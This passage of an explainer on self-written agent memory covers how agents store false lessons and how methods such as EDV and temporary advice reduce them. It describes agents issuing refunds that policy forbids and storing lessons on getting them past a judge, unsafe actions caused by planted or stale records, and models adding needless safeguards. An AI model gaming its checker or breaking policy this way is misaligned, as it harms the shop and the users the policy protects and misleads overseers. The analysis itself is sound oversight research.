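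The proposed remedy, EDV, uses three models. Two models each attempt every task twice, and a third compares the four trajectories and writes lessons. The first two then review each lesson separately, and the system stores it only if both approve. None of the models sees the correct answers. The table's middle column gives the share of stored lessons that people judged to endorse a mistake, measured on a set of retail tasks. The last column gives the average success rate on new airline, retail and telecom tasks.

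| How the system writes lessons | Lessons endorsing a mistake | Success on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No lessons | none stored | 76.4% |
| Direct self-reflection | 22% | 76.5% |
| ReasoningBank | 16% | 77.9% |
| ReasoningBank, comparing four attempts | 11% | 81.1% |
| EDV | 5% | 85.1% |

Plain self-reflection, the version closest to the basic loop, added almost nothing on new tasks. Comparing several attempts helped much more, perhaps because a successful attempt is evidence against a wrong explanation of why another failed.

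EDV can help even when one model fills all the roles. On retail tasks that the system had already seen, success was 82.2% without lessons, 86.6% with one model, and 88.6% with three. In the review step, requiring both reviewers to approve a lesson removed 88% of the incorrect lessons but also 18% of the correct ones.

Sina's *清华等联手破解AI"自我催眠"难题* (2026), a Chinese news report on the June version of the paper, describes another test in which adding 10% false lessons to a memory lowered success from 82.5% to 77.2%.

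A false lesson becomes harder to remove once other lessons depend on it. Suppose the solver follows the discount note, answers 28% to the first voter question, and then judges its own answer correct. The system may then store a second note, based on this apparent success, that recommends multiplication for shares of a population. Deleting the discount note would leave the second note in place. The system can store a false lesson even when the verdict is correct, because, as *Hippo* points out, a right answer can hide flawed reasoning.

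EDV's experiments don't test this process, because the memory stays fixed while the agent works on the test tasks. Wang and colleagues looked for it by tracing each new rule back to the attempts it came from and checking which stored rules were in the agent's input at the time. They flagged a rule if agents did worse on tasks where they retrieved it. In most of the six settings, rules descended from flagged rules were more likely to be flagged, by up to 55 percentage points. But hard tasks could produce the same pattern, since agents would retrieve both the old and new rules on tasks they usually fail.

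The proposed remedy is to store only trajectories and outcomes. When a new task arrives, the system can write temporary advice based on similar past attempts, which it discards after the task. The table compares this with storing the advice for later tasks.

| Model and test | Advice stored | Advice discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 26.7% | 54.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 34.0% | 46.3% |
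| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 92.7% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 47.3% | 54.0% |

Discarding the advice worked better than storing it every time. Stored errors that reproduce themselves could explain this, but temporary advice also fits the current task better. In a separate test on WebShop, GPT-5.5 checked each rule before the system stored it, which raised success from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding the approved rules to the system that discards its advice lowered that system's success from 56.0% to 44.0%. Rules that pass a quality check can evidently still hurt performance on tasks they don't fit.

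The wording of the analyst's instructions can also produce false lessons. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) cites a study in which models asked to improve an agent's surrounding software added safeguards against failures that had never happened. One cause was an instruction worded as if the failures had occurred. Mistake Notebook Learning reduces this risk by asking for an analysis only after an answer key shows that an answer is wrong.

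### When lessons weaken the rules

A notebook tends to keep advice that satisfies the checker, which may not test everything people care about. Suppose a customer-service agent issues a refund that the shop's policy forbids. The payment software accepts it, and a judge model marks the task as successful. The agent may then store a lesson on how to get such refunds through. An acceptance test that uses the same judge would keep the lesson because it raises the measured success rate. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of EDV, which is that a tool's acceptance of an action doesn't prove that the action followed the rules.

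To detect this drift, developers have to count rule violations separately from successes, with and without the notebook. In Peng and colleagues' results, removing the false record hardly improved task success but cut unsafe actions from 42.7% to 9.3%. Requiring approval for each action prevented all unsafe actions, but only 36.0% of tasks ended correctly. Approval also left the false record in memory, where it could cause further attempts at unsafe actions.

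Records can become unsafe without tampering, because projects and policies change. Peng and colleagues also examined 100 sessions between real users and coding agents. A model flagged 60 possible cases where an agent had acted on old information despite evidence against it, and 40 passed a check of the cited messages and their order. The consequences included failed tasks, corrections by users and unsafe changes to files. These cases are less certain than the controlled results, but they suggest the problem is fairly common in practice.

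The controlled tests begin with one planted error, so they can't show whether an agent that writes its own notes for months becomes less careful or starts to prefer whatever its checker rewards. Testing that would require repeating the same safety tasks as the notebook grows.

### What people can do with readable notes

A person can read an agent's notebook, correct or delete an entry, and run the agent again. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) shows that this can help. Its agents recorded what they learned in text files, and one had falsely written that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. When the experimenters deleted this belief, the agent's score for building tall towers went up. Deleting another agent's note about a technique for shattering rocks made its towers worse, so that note had been useful.

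When lessons are trained into an adapter's weights, developers can unload the adapter, but they can't read it to find a false lesson. They can only test the model's behaviour and guess which lesson was responsible.

But deleting a note may not be enough, because trajectories and later notes can contain the same mistake. Recording which notes were in the input during every attempt, as Wang and colleagues did for their analysis, can make the clean-up easier. If the discount note turns out to be misleading, a developer can find the voter answer it influenced and any note written from that answer. StateWise keeps the original record and the evidence for each correction, so people can also review a repair that turns out to be wrong.

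Companies have begun to automate this upkeep. Anthropic's "dreaming" for Claude reviews past sessions and reorganises memory. Merging duplicates was the most effective single edit in DeepEdu-F's finance tests, so this kind of process could well help. It could also drop an important condition, or combine several copies of one false lesson into a rule that looks well supported. Keeping the previous version of the memory would let developers compare it with the new one and restore it if necessary.

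Reading an agent's notes helps with oversight only if the notes are true and the agent uses them. A false note can look reasonable to a reviewer who sees only the advice, so an overseer also needs the evidence behind each note, as the people who judged the lessons in Zhu and colleagues' study had. If the agent ignores its notes, an overseer can learn little from even sensible ones about what it will do. StateWise's method of changing one record and checking whether the planned action changes can identify the notes that affect behaviour. If no note makes a difference, the behaviour has another cause, such as the weights or the rest of the input, and editing the notes won't fix it.
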